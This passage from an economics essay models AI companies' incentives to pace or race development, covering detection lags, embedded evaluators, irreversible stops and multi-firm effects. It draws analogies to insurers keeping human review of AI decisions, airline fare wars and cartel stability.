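After the rival responds, the net rate of decline is c = r + λ − α + β. Adding the two stretches gives the value of a secret race:

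(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/c

In the table, 1/a is T, the value of racing forever against a pacer, and 1/c is P. Pacing, worth R, is therefore at least as good as a secret race when:

e^(−aL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This has the same form as the insurers' condition, with e^(−aL) in place of d^k. At a hazard of 0.9, a is 2.4 and the right-hand side is 0.232, so the lag L can be at most 0.61. At 0.6, a is 2.1 and the right-hand side is 0.832, so L can be at most about 0.09. At 0.5, L must be zero. At 1 or above, pacing holds however long the lag is, because racing isn't worth the danger even when it goes undetected.

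These limits are in the model's own units of time, and they illustrate how the lag works rather than estimate its length in years. If r = 3 stood for a return of 12% a year, one unit would last about 26 years and the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would be 16 years. But the profits of two firms racing side by side would then grow by only about 4% a year, far more slowly than in the AI industry. The model also requires r to be larger than α − β, so it can't represent a boom in which profits are expected to grow forever at a rate above the owners' discount rate.

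Patience matters again once there is a lag, even if the hazard is constant. At a hazard of 0.9, halving r to 1.5 raises the limit from 0.61 to 1.41, and doubling r to 6 lowers it to 0.29. Changing r does not move the cutoffs for a lag of zero. An impatient firm can therefore be trusted to pace only if others can watch it closely.

Fudenberg and Koh's limit stays the same for as long as the firms pace. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two governments that pause AI development, the time available for a response shrinks. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a government secretly breaks out, the faster it advances. In the worked example, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader when the pause begins and only 5.74 months two years later. Cooperation needs at least 6.89 months, so it fails after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend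 cooperation to 31.8 months. A lag that is tolerable when an agreement starts may therefore become too long, even if inspectors work as well as before.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows research from within the company. Their example is METR, which tests AI systems. If rivals learn of a secret race as it begins, it can produce only a small lead, so the temptation to start one mostly disappears. Pacing instead of racing is worth about 4% of a firm's value at a hazard of 0.6 and about 16% at 0.9, so purely selfish firms might pay for an evaluator.

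One AI company, Anthropic, has taken up the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for others, and Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had since begun working with such evaluators.

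However, an evaluator can shorten the lag only if rivals learn what it sees, and an evaluator concerned mainly with safety may have reasons not to tell them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks inside AI companies, METR explained that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader who commented on the report pointed to a footnote under which companies could leave the process silently at any time. These features need not weaken the evaluators' work on safety, but a rival trying to tell whether a competitor had started to race would need to compare companies and to know whether the competitor had left the process. A regular public statement of whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace might be enough, and would reveal few trade secrets.

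Evaluators also affect pacing only in the middle region. Below the lower cutoff, both firms want to race and have no use for better information about each other. Above the upper cutoff, they can pace without that information.

The lag model is probably too pessimistic in treating an internal model as harmless until deployment, whereas METR's pilot was about the dangers of AI agents that companies use internally. If racing in secret exposes a firm to disaster before its new models earn anything, it is less tempting than the formula implies.

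### More than two firms

In this model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so one outsider that races can undo an agreement between all the others. The others would then face the danger anyway and fall behind, as in the last column of the table. Fudenberg and Koh don't extend their results beyond two firms, but other models suggest that the number of firms matters a great deal.

In Gan's model, AI labs cannot retaliate against one another. When there are two labs, they put 11% of their computing power into capabilities research. With three labs the share is 50%, and with four it is 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Labs speed up as others join because each bears a smaller share of the danger it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't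 depend on the number of labs. If each lab brings its own fixed danger, labs may slow down as others join, though the total risk still rises in every case that Gan computes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, also finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed.

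It is less clear whether one firm's restraint spreads to others. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which describes research by Dziuda and colleagues, competitors should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. Gan finds that the response to a small slowdown depends on the number of labs. With two labs, the other always slows. With three, the others slow only if the prize for commercial leadership is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount. A drastic slowdown has more effect, but if one of three labs cuts its research to the level that would be best for all of them, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The resulting reduction in risk is only 27% of what a rule for all three would bring.

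The two-firm result is therefore a best case. It may apply when two leaders are far ahead of everyone else, because a distant follower doesn't affect the frontier until it catches up.

### Danger that nobody can measure

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the hazard and can see the safety line, but real companies disagree about both. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other 0.3. The second expects 0.435 from racing and only 0.4 from pacing, so it races. No threat from the first firm can change that, so the less worried firm determines the outcome for both.

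Shared uncertainty also weakens restraint. If both firms know that the hazard is 0.6, pacing can be an equilibrium. If they think it equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the average is still 0.6, but racing is now worth 0.406, the average of 0.5 and 0.313, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Uncertainty favors racing because the losses are limited if the danger is real, since the race ends early, while the gains keep growing if it isn't. Evidence that reduced this uncertainty could therefore help sustain restraint even if it left the average estimate unchanged.

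Firms that misjudge the safety line may also pace together in the danger zone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two rules for a lab that doesn't know how productive its safety research will be. Under fixed development dates, the risk depends on how the research turns out, while a ceiling on the monthly hazard limits the risk and lets the delay vary. Pacing along a safety line resembles the ceiling, but someone has to estimate the hazard before either firm can follow the line or accuse the other of crossing it.

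### Safety that advances by itself

Nobody in the model pays for safety or can neglect it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, permanent pacing is possible only if the safety speed g is at least 0.1. Above 0.55, the firms would pace even without the threat of retaliation. Faster safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the safe pace is closer to full speed, so the firms give up less growth. But when the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety moves almost as fast as the firms, because a race then takes so long to become dangerous.

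If the firms had to pay for safety research that protected both of them, each would be tempted to leave the cost to the other, and g might fall to a level where neither wanted to pace. Better safety research can also encourage speed. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. This conflicts less with Fudenberg and Koh than it appears to, because their pacing firms also speed up when g rises. But those firms stay at the safety line as they speed up, and Gan's labs have no such line.

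The fixed top speed of 1 is a more important simplification for AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If the top speed rises while safety stays at 0.5, the lower cutoff in this example becomes the top speed minus 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, permanent pacing then fails once firms can race more than 40% faster. Even if AI speeds up safety research in the same proportion, pacing fails once both are more than 80% faster, because the firms give up more growth by holding back. Rapid capability gains can therefore end restraint in this example even if the firms' horizons don't shorten. They could also make racing more dangerous, and a higher hazard would favor restraint.

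By the same calculation, a legal limit on top speed would make voluntary pacing below that limit easier to sustain, because a firm that defected would gain less. Amodei's principles for legislation in the November essay include a similar speed limit, intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### Firms that never fail

In this model, only disaster can end a firm. Real AI companies can also run out of money, and the effect depends on whether slowing down makes that more likely. If a firm faces the same constant chance of failure at any speed, and we ignore what its rival would gain from its collapse, the firm behaves as if r were higher. This changes nothing when the hazard is constant and detection is immediate, but when there is a detection lag, it shortens the longest tolerable lag, just as impatience does.

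If pacing itself makes a company more likely to fail, for instance because investors prefer the faster company, the case for restraint is weaker. An additional failure rate of 0.2 while pacing raises the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, so a hazard of 0.6 is no longer high enough to support pacing. A company has to fear a common disaster more than it fears going bankrupt alone. One that is short of money could reasonably fear bankruptcy more, whatever its managers think about the dangers of AI.

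### From the pace of AI to human oversight

Slowing AI development and keeping people in charge of decisions are both forms of restraint that a rival can exploit, and a threat to respond in kind can protect either one. This model's special reason for restraint, a disaster that ruins everyone, applies less well to delegation. An insurer that stops reviewing its AI system's decisions may harm its patients and pay for some of its own mistakes, but it doesn't usually put its competitor out of business. Insurers whose patients bear most of the harm are like firms in the model with a very low hazard.

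The harm also accumulates differently. In the model, the most advanced firm determines the danger, so a firm that is behind makes nobody safer by slowing down. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would build up across many companies and governments, and one company that kept its reviewers would reduce it a little whatever the others did. That makes restraint by a single firm more useful to society. But each firm's own contribution is too small to put the firm itself at much risk, so it lacks the self-interested reason to stop that the leader has in the model.

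A closer parallel to pacing would be to hand over each kind of decision only after tests had shown that an AI system could make it reliably. The progress of testing would then set the safety line, and a company would defect by delegating a decision before the tests supported it. Companies would have a reason to keep to this pace if one firm's failure could discredit all of them, leading to new laws or a loss of customers' trust. Unlike the model's firms, which can pause but never give up a capability, a company could also reverse a mistake by bringing people back, if it still had staff who knew how to do the work.

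The two kinds of restraint overlap most when the delegated work is AI research. A lab that keeps people in charge of each important research decision limits both how much it delegates and how fast it moves. A rival that defects by removing those people saves their wages and develops its next model sooner.

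## Two firms that can stop only once

Retaliation has so far depended on a firm's ability to abandon its own restraint. An insurer that kept its reviewers can dismiss them once its rival does, and the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can speed up again whenever they like. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms develops its technology at a fixed speed until it chooses to stop. The paper assumes that a firm that has stopped can never restart, because rebuilding the necessary teams, infrastructure and organisation may cost too much. Such a firm therefore cannot punish a rival that carries on.

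As in the pacing model, a firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard again depends on the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies, but this model has no safety line. The hazard never falls as the frontier advances. Once both firms have stopped, it disappears, and each firm keeps earning from what it has already built. The danger therefore comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology, as if disaster lay at some unknown point ahead and the firms were safe if they stopped before reaching it.

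### How far the race goes when firms see each other stop

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. If the firm continues a moment longer, all its later profits rise by a small proportion, but it also has a small chance of losing them all. It should continue as long as the proportional gain from another unit of technology exceeds the hazard. The discount rate doesn't matter here, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

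Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find two limits on the frontier:

- The ceiling is the first point at which a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and frozen there. While both are racing, a firm that reasons this way is too optimistic, because its rival is advancing too.
- The floor is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist.

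In every equilibrium, the frontier ends up between the floor and the ceiling.

In one example, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm with technology x, whose rival has technology y, earns e^(0.3x) × e^x/(e^x + e^y). The first factor is the size of its prize and the second is its market share. The proportional gain from another unit of technology is 0.3 plus the rival's current share, since that share is what the firm can still take. The hazard at frontier t is 0.2e^(0.4t).

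When the firms are level, the rival's share is 0.5 and the gain is 0.8. The ceiling is where the hazard reaches the same level:

0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = ln 4/0.4 = 3.47

At the floor, the rival is still at zero and its share is 1/(e^t + 1). Setting 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) equal to the hazard gives t = 1.91. The chance of disaster before the frontier stops is 44% if it stops at the floor and 78% if it stops at the ceiling.

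The argument for the ceiling works backwards from the last firm still developing. Suppose the frontier has reached 3.47 without a disaster.

- If one firm has already stopped, the other has at least half the market. Another unit would raise its profit by at most 0.8, while the hazard is 0.8 and rising, so it stops at once.
- If both are still developing, either can end the race. Its rival will see it stop and, by the previous step, will stop too. A firm that continues can at best hope that its rival stays where it is, and even then continuing pays less than stopping. So it stops.

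The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, because each can expect the others to stop in turn after it does. It requires that every firm see each stop immediately and know that the others are rational.

The floor exists because the last firm still developing always has a rival at zero or further ahead. A more advanced rival holds more of the market, so the firm has at least as much left to win as it would against a rival at zero.

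### Why the firms don't stop sooner

Both firms would gain by agreeing to stop much earlier. If they advance together, their shares stay equal and their profits grow by only 0.3 per unit, so the best common stopping point is where the hazard reaches 0.3. This happens at t = 1.01, with a 22% chance of disaster. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a firm at the start, with a discount rate of 0.1.

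| Outcome for the firm | Value |
|---|---|
| It continues alone to 2.34 after its rival stops at 1.01 (T) | 7.1 |
| Both stop at 1.01 (R) | 5.3 |
| Both continue to the ceiling at 3.47 (P) | 3.6 |
| It stops at 1.01 and its rival continues to 2.34 (S) | 1.9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma without the usual remedy, the threat of retaliation. Once a firm has stopped at 1.01, it cannot punish a rival that continues to 2.34. With these numbers, a firm that stops first at any point before the ceiling gets a lower payoff than if both reach it, so both firms go to the ceiling in every equilibrium. Both would do better if neither started the race, since each would then get 5.0.

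Perfect observation therefore limits the race but does not make it safe. It leads the firms to stop only at the point where neither would want to continue alone. Stronger competition for market share raises the ceiling. If the firms always split the market equally, the ceiling and the floor are both 1.01. If the contest is much steeper than in this example, one firm may stop early while the other continues to a point short of the ceiling.

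Shorter commercial horizons would not change either limit, but different beliefs about the danger would. A firm that expects the hazard always to stay below the gain has no ceiling. Gan notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5 to 10%. Executives who share that view may be far from any point at which they would stop under this model.

### When a stop takes time to notice

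Suppose next that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. The detection rate is ω (omega), so the average delay is 1/ω. The delay hurts the firm that stops first, because its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop. In the insurers' case, a delay let the defector profit for longer.

To isolate this effect, Fudenberg and Koh use the pacing model's profit formula. They set α = 0.5 for a firm's own technology and β = 0.25 for its rival's, with a discount rate of r = 0.1 and a constant hazard of λ = 1. The hazard exceeds α from the start, so the ceiling is zero, and a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic expressed a similar preference at Davos in January 2026.

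Per unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

- Both stop now: 1/r = 10
- Both race forever: 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18
- One stops and its rival never does: 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74 to the one that stops

(The paper's general assumptions require r to exceed α − β, which its own numbers don't satisfy, but these values are finite because disaster cuts the growth short.)

A firm that stops first starts with the worst of these values and moves up to the best if the news arrives in time:

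0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35)

This is more than 1.18 when ω is above rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15. If detection is slower than that, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although in others both firms stop. If detection is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

An average lag of 15 is tolerable even though two racing firms can expect disaster after one unit of time. The news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster, but a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. Patience matters more here than it did for the ceiling. At a discount rate of 0.3, the longest tolerable lag falls from 15 to 5.

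Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second, because it can keep developing until it hears that its rival has stopped and so finish slightly ahead. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. In this example, stopping second instead of first is worth about 0.63 when the average lag is 0.1, but only 0.07 when it is 0.01. While both firms delay, each loses value at an initial rate of 7.5 per unit of time, so a long wait would lose a firm more than it could gain by stopping second.

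Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of order 1/ω when detection is fast enough, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. With these numbers, the guarantee applies only to average lags below about 0.054. It is also loose, since at a lag of 0.01 it limits the expected overshoot to 0.18, eighteen times the lag.

### When a rival may never stop

In the reputation models of 1982, a small chance that a rival was committed to tit for tat helped cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh add the opposite possibility, that a rival will never stop, whatever the other firm does. Each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise belongs to this "crazy" type. Such a firm need not actually be crazy, since a rational firm that believed the hazard was below 0.5 would behave the same way.

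A firm that stops beside a rival of this type gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. Whether it takes that risk depends on how the firms try to coordinate.

They can stop together at an agreed moment, without waiting for proof. The temptation is to keep going until the news confirms that the rival has stopped. If the rival has indeed stopped, waiting costs 5/(ω + 0.6), because the danger continues in the meantime. Stopping on time is worthwhile if:

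p × 5/(ω + 0.6) ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44

Alternatively, one firm can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow when it hears. If V is the value of stopping first from the previous formula, this is worthwhile if:

p × (V − 1.18) ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44

These two conditions divide trust into three zones. The table gives them for an average lag of 2 (ω = 0.5).

| Probability that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
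|---|---|
| Below 8.8% | No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 8.8% to 17.4% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or no firm may ever stop |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may all stop at once, and an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (b/a)², where b is the odds of rationality at the 17.4% boundary and a is the actual odds. At 50% trust, this upper limit is 4.4%.

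The trust required seems surprisingly low, but it depends on how dangerous the race is. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone would disappear, and no firm would stop unless it thought its rival was at least 38% likely to be rational. A firm needs more trust when the race is less dangerous, because it loses more by stopping alone and gains less by ending the race.

If firms' low trust in each other is accurate, restraint by the rational ones can do almost nothing for safety. When each firm has a 17.4% chance of being rational, both are rational only 3% of the time, and in all other cases at least one firm races on until the disaster. The zones matter most when firms are too suspicious of each other. Two firms that would both have stopped may then race on until the disaster because neither believes the other would stop.

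### Why faster news can destroy restraint and then restore it

Faster detection affects the two kinds of coordination in opposite ways. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof, so one that is due to stop at the agreed moment has more reason to delay.

At a trust level of 8.3%, close to the example that Fudenberg and Koh use, the expected loss from stopping beside a rival that never stops is 0.92 × 0.44 = 0.40. A firm will stop at the agreed moment only if it expects to lose at least 0.40 by waiting for proof, and will stop first only if it expects to gain at least 0.40 by doing so.

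| Average lag | Expected cost of waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 | Rational firms can stop together |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Nobody ever stops |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | Stopping first pays |

Joint stopping breaks down once the detection lag falls below about 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about 0.56. Between those two values, better information has made everyone worse off. Even at a lag of 0.5, the proven upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%. It falls to 30% as detection becomes immediate.

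This is a reason not to assume that every improvement in monitoring helps, including the embedded evaluators that look useful for pacing. But it happens only in a narrow range of trust, about 7% to 12% with these numbers and about 34% to 42% with a hazard of 0.6. Above that range, faster news moves the firms straight from the middle zone to the high one. Two firms within the range might do better to agree on a common stopping time first and then improve their monitoring in one large step.

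### Delegation that is hard to restart or reverse

The model fits cases where a firm stops by dismantling what it would need to start again. An AI company might disband its research team and give up its computing contracts, or a manufacturer might close an automated operation and let its engineers go. When progress is fast, even a simple pause can be irreversible, because a company that has been away for two years may be unable to catch up. Such a company can no longer threaten its rivals, and if it foresees this, it will be reluctant to stop first.

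Firms may find restraint easier to sustain if they give up capacity in stages. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. In the best symmetric equilibria, cooperation rises gradually, since a player can still respond to a defection by withholding its next increase. But with smooth payoffs, cooperation never reaches the efficient level, however patient the players are. Firms that gave up capacity in stages could make the same threat, whereas a firm that stops permanently in one step has no further step to withhold.

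The assumption is mostly wrong for human review, because an insurer can still retaliate by dismissing its reviewers. However, delegation may be irreversible once the experienced reviewers have left and nobody is training new ones. This gives the threat of retaliation its full force, but insurers that mistook bad luck for defection could not return to cooperation after a few quarters, so one false alarm could end human review permanently.

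Decisions a firm has already delegated remain risky after it stops delegating new ones, whereas the basic model assumes that stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger persists, a firm compares the gain from advancing with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard λ rises with the frontier. A severe but constant hazard gives the firm no reason to stop, because it bears that hazard either way. In the market-share example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the gain for level firms is 0.8, so the ceiling disappears. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of the frontier prolongs the race, because firms that expect to be ruined anyway have less to protect.

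If the harm from delegation adds up across firms, a firm that stops also makes it safer for its rival to continue. Fudenberg and Koh find that a ceiling still exists in that case if the danger ends when development does, but the ceiling depends on the lower hazard a firm faces when developing alone.

It is also wrong to assume that a stop is permanent when a company pauses training but keeps its staff and computers in place. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume, because the argument for it relies on stops being permanent. The threat to resume could support either an early stop, such as the one at 1.01 that both firms wanted, or a race past the ceiling.

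A reversible pause lasts only as long as both sides find it worth keeping. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, racing carries an 80% probability of global catastrophe, and a pause that both governments keep for 24 months reduces it to 6.7%. But in the basic case, cooperation fails about five months before that pause is complete. With matched safety research, cooperation lasts 25.5 months. That is long enough for the 24-month pause but not for a 36-month one, which would reduce the risk to 2.3%.

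## Airlines and cartels: how failing firms and booming markets end restraint

A pause that either side can end lasts only while each side would lose more from its collapse than it could gain by leaving first. Firms that jointly keep prices high are in the same position, and economists have studied them for much longer than they have studied AI companies. Each firm passes up the quick gain from undercutting the others (T) because a price war would follow (P) and end the profits from the high price (R). Only this mechanism carries over to human review or a slower pace of development. Price restraint harms customers, who pay more than they would if the firms competed, so the public gains when it fails.

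Unlike most of the laboratory games, these markets also have firms that can run out of money and stakes that rise and fall.

### Why a failing firm has less to fear

In the insurers' case, there was a 95% chance each quarter that both would still be competing in the next. Suppose instead that one insurer is in trouble and the other is sure to last. If the healthy insurer takes four quarters to respond to a defection, the troubled one keeps its reviewers only if it gives profits a year from now at least half the weight of profits today. Its owners want a return of 12% a year, so it keeps them only if its chance of surviving the year is at least 56% (0.56/1.12 = 0.5). If the owners wanted 30%, the chance would have to be at least 65%.

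Debt can undermine restraint even in a firm that isn't about to fail. Maksimovic (1988), in *Capital Structure in Repeated Oligopolies*, showed that when a few firms compete repeatedly, there is a limit to how much debt each can carry without undermining restraint. The limit depends on the number of firms, the discount rate and how strongly customers react to prices, among other things.

Limited liability shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose each insurer owes its lenders b million dollars a quarter. Under restraint, the owners keep 3 − b. If their insurer defects and the rival responds in the next quarter, they keep 5 − b once, and then profit falls to 1. If b is more than 1, the insurer can no longer pay its lenders. The owners walk away with what they have already taken out, and the lenders bear the rest of the punishment. Restraint is at least as good for the owners when:

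(3 − b)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 − b, which gives δ ≥ 2/(5 − b)

This is the usual threshold of 0.5 at b = 1, and it rises to 0.67 at b = 2 and 0.8 at b = 2.5. With the insurers' discount factor of 0.923 and a lag of four quarters, restraint survives debt payments of up to $2.25 million out of a quarterly profit of $3 million. The limit falls to about $1.2 million with a lag of eight quarters. The owners are as patient as before, but they bear less of the punishment.

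A large payment that is due soon can make patience irrelevant. An insurer that must find $4 million this quarter or close will be $1 million short if it keeps its reviewers, but will earn $5 million and survive if it dismisses them. It will therefore defect at any discount factor, because it would close before it could benefit from restraint.

A weak firm also changes what its stronger rivals want. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, cite a model by Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in which strong firms would rather push out a failing competitor than cooperate with one they can't rely on. Suppose the troubled insurer would last only two quarters of mutual defection, after which its rival would have the whole market and earn 6 a quarter. Starting that war pays the rival when:

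1 + δ + 6δ²/(1 − δ) ≥ 3/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.63

Here patience makes restraint less likely, because only a patient firm will accept two bad quarters to gain a monopoly later. Predation by the more efficient firm also becomes more likely as the discount factor rises in the model in *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints*.

### Airline fare wars

US airlines have fought many price wars since deregulation in 1978. Morrison and Winston (1996), in *Causes and Consequences of Airline Fare Wars*, followed 521 busy routes from 1979 to 1995. In their definition, a fare war starts when a route's average fare falls by at least 20% in one quarter and ends when the fare next rises. The average war lasted 1.8 quarters and cut fares by 32%. Fares eventually recovered after 61% of the wars, though this took 8.4 quarters on average. Between Los Angeles and San Francisco, for example, a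 war that began in 1990 cut the average one-way fare from $93 to $50, and the fare regained its old level seven quarters after the war ended.

This pattern looks more like the short punishments in the insurers' case than grim trigger. In that case, two quarters of mutual defection were enough if the rival responded in the next quarter, and airlines know a lot about each other's prices. But Morrison and Winston leave open whether the wars were punishments or breakdowns. Some steep price drops also came from new low-cost airlines or seasonal discounts. They tried to separate these out statistically.

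Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, found that among 14 major airlines between 1985 and 1992, those in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, particularly if they had a lot of debt relative to their assets. This is what the insurers' debt example predicts. Causation may also run the other way, because Morrison and Winston found that fare wars substantially reduced the industry's profits, especially after 1990. One war could therefore weaken an airline enough to make it start the next.

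Airlines close to bankruptcy seem to cut their fares only modestly. According to *Do Airlines in Chapter 11 Harm Their Rivals?*, a US airline's prices typically fall somewhat before it files for bankruptcy protection and stay slightly lower for two or three quarters afterwards. This timing is consistent with an airline giving less weight to future profits when it may not survive.

A failing airline can also save money on service. Service is a closer parallel to human review, because an airline pays for it now to keep customers later. In *How do firm financial conditions affect product quality and pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios studied mishandled baggage and punctuality as well as fares. They found that financial distress and formal bankruptcy affected quality differently, so a company under court protection may not behave like one still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

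Morrison and Winston also found that, in their data, meeting on many routes intensified competition between airlines. In theory, this overlap should have the opposite effect, because rivals can punish each other on every route they share, which should make restraint easier to maintain.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

Cartels are groups of firms that agree on prices or divide up customers. Courts won't enforce these agreements and authorities try to break them up, yet many last for years. Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 29. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow 2015) found an average of 6.15 years and a median of 5 among 490 US cartels. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006) put the average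 at about five years across many studies, with many cartels collapsing within a year and some lasting decades.

These averages are probably too high, because prosecutors may never notice a cartel that falls apart in a few months. The authorities also ended most of the international cartels, as the table shows.

| Main cause of the breakup | Cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action without a voluntary amnesty application | 49 | 7.8 |
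| A member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Producers outside the cartel grew | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was the main cause of only six breakups, although it was common and many cartels tolerated a little of it. Levenstein and Suslow treat amnesty applications as defection, because a member that confesses has decided the cartel is no longer worth keeping. They class breakups caused by amnesty applications, cheating or outside competition as "natural" deaths, which occurred at a rate of roughly 5% a year.

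They then used Busse's measures of financial condition to test whether a weak member makes a natural death more likely. In years when at least one member's income did not cover its interest payments, the risk was 3.4 times as high, or very roughly 18% a year, so most of these cartels would still survive the year. The estimate is imprecise because only about 20 of the 499 cartel-years in that analysis included such a member. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 10 for this ratio.

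Levenstein and Suslow's US study found no significant effect of financial distress, but it was a weaker test. Most of the firms were private, so the researchers had to use the finances of listed companies in the same industry, which may reveal little about a cartel's weakest member.

The two studies also differ on interest rates. Short-term market rates had no effect on the international cartels, while US cartels broke up more often when inflation-adjusted long-term rates were high. Theory predicts the second result, but Levenstein and Suslow note that prosecutors' priorities largely drove the timing of US breakups, so the result may partly reflect waves of enforcement that coincided with high rates. In the insurers' case, too, an ordinary change in the discount rate made little difference.

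Firms seem to know that debt endangers collusion. According to *Capital Structure Under Collusion*, cartel members reduce their leverage while they collude, even though higher profits would normally make borrowing more attractive. This fits Maksimovic's theory, though the firms may also repay debt because their higher profits let them afford to.

Nearly all the international cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but only 19% carried it out, and those were about four times as likely to break up on their own. Cartels with an agreed way to compensate members who sold less than their share had about one seventh of the usual risk of breaking up this way. These are correlations, and a cartel may retaliate against members because it is already failing. Still, successful cartels put much of their effort into preventing disputes. About 80% exchanged information so that members could monitor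 each other, and all of them held meetings in person. AI companies would probably need similar contact, which antitrust law may limit.

### Booms and declines

A booming market can weaken restraint or strengthen it, depending on what firms expect to follow. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6 a year, a firm that defects this year, when all payoffs are twice their normal size, gains 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. The punishment lowers its payoff by 2 in every later year of normal size, and this loss rises and falls with the size of the market. The table compares the gain from defecting with the loss from punishment.

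| What both firms expect | Gain from defecting now | Cost of punishment | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes stay at twice the normal level | 4 | 6.0 | Holds |
| Stakes return to normal next year | 4 | 3.0 | Fails |
| Stakes grow 20% a year | 4 | 10.3 | Holds |
| Stakes shrink 30% a year | 4 | 2.9 | Fails |

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines the case in the second row. Its basic model draws each period's demand independently, so a boom does not predict high demand later. The boom raises the gain from defecting without raising the cost of punishment. Firms in the model respond by cooperating less during the boom rather than ending cooperation. If the gain from defecting is proportional to the share of claims a rival still reviews, the insurers in the second row could review three quarters of claims during the boom. The gain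 would then fall to 3, the same as the cost, and they could return to full review the next year.

Real booms often last for a while, so Haltiwanger and Harrington's *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* lets demand follow a cycle. In their model, the gain from defecting is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, when a price war would cost them little profit. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

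Suppose the stakes follow a six-year cycle of 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2.7, and the discount factor is 0.7. In the peak year, defecting gains 6.0 immediately and forfeits 8.3 in discounted future payoffs. A year later, it gains 5.4 and forfeits only 6.4, because three poor years lie ahead. The margin in favour of restraint is smallest just after the peak, when the stakes are still high and everyone can foresee the decline.

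Evidence from cartels gives these theories little direct support. Levenstein and Suslow found no clear link between ordinary business cycles and breakups in either of their samples, although earlier studies that included the Great Depression and the Second World War did. But Rotemberg and Saloner predict lower prices in a boom, which a cartel can survive, so counting breakups does not test their theory directly. They found the behaviour of railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices consistent with it. Among airlines, Morrison and Winston found that unpredictable economic growth was one of the main influences on fare wars. Airlines order aircraft years ahead, so a wrong forecast leaves them with too many seats or too few. AI companies that commit to data centres years in advance could face the same problem.

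### Fast innovation

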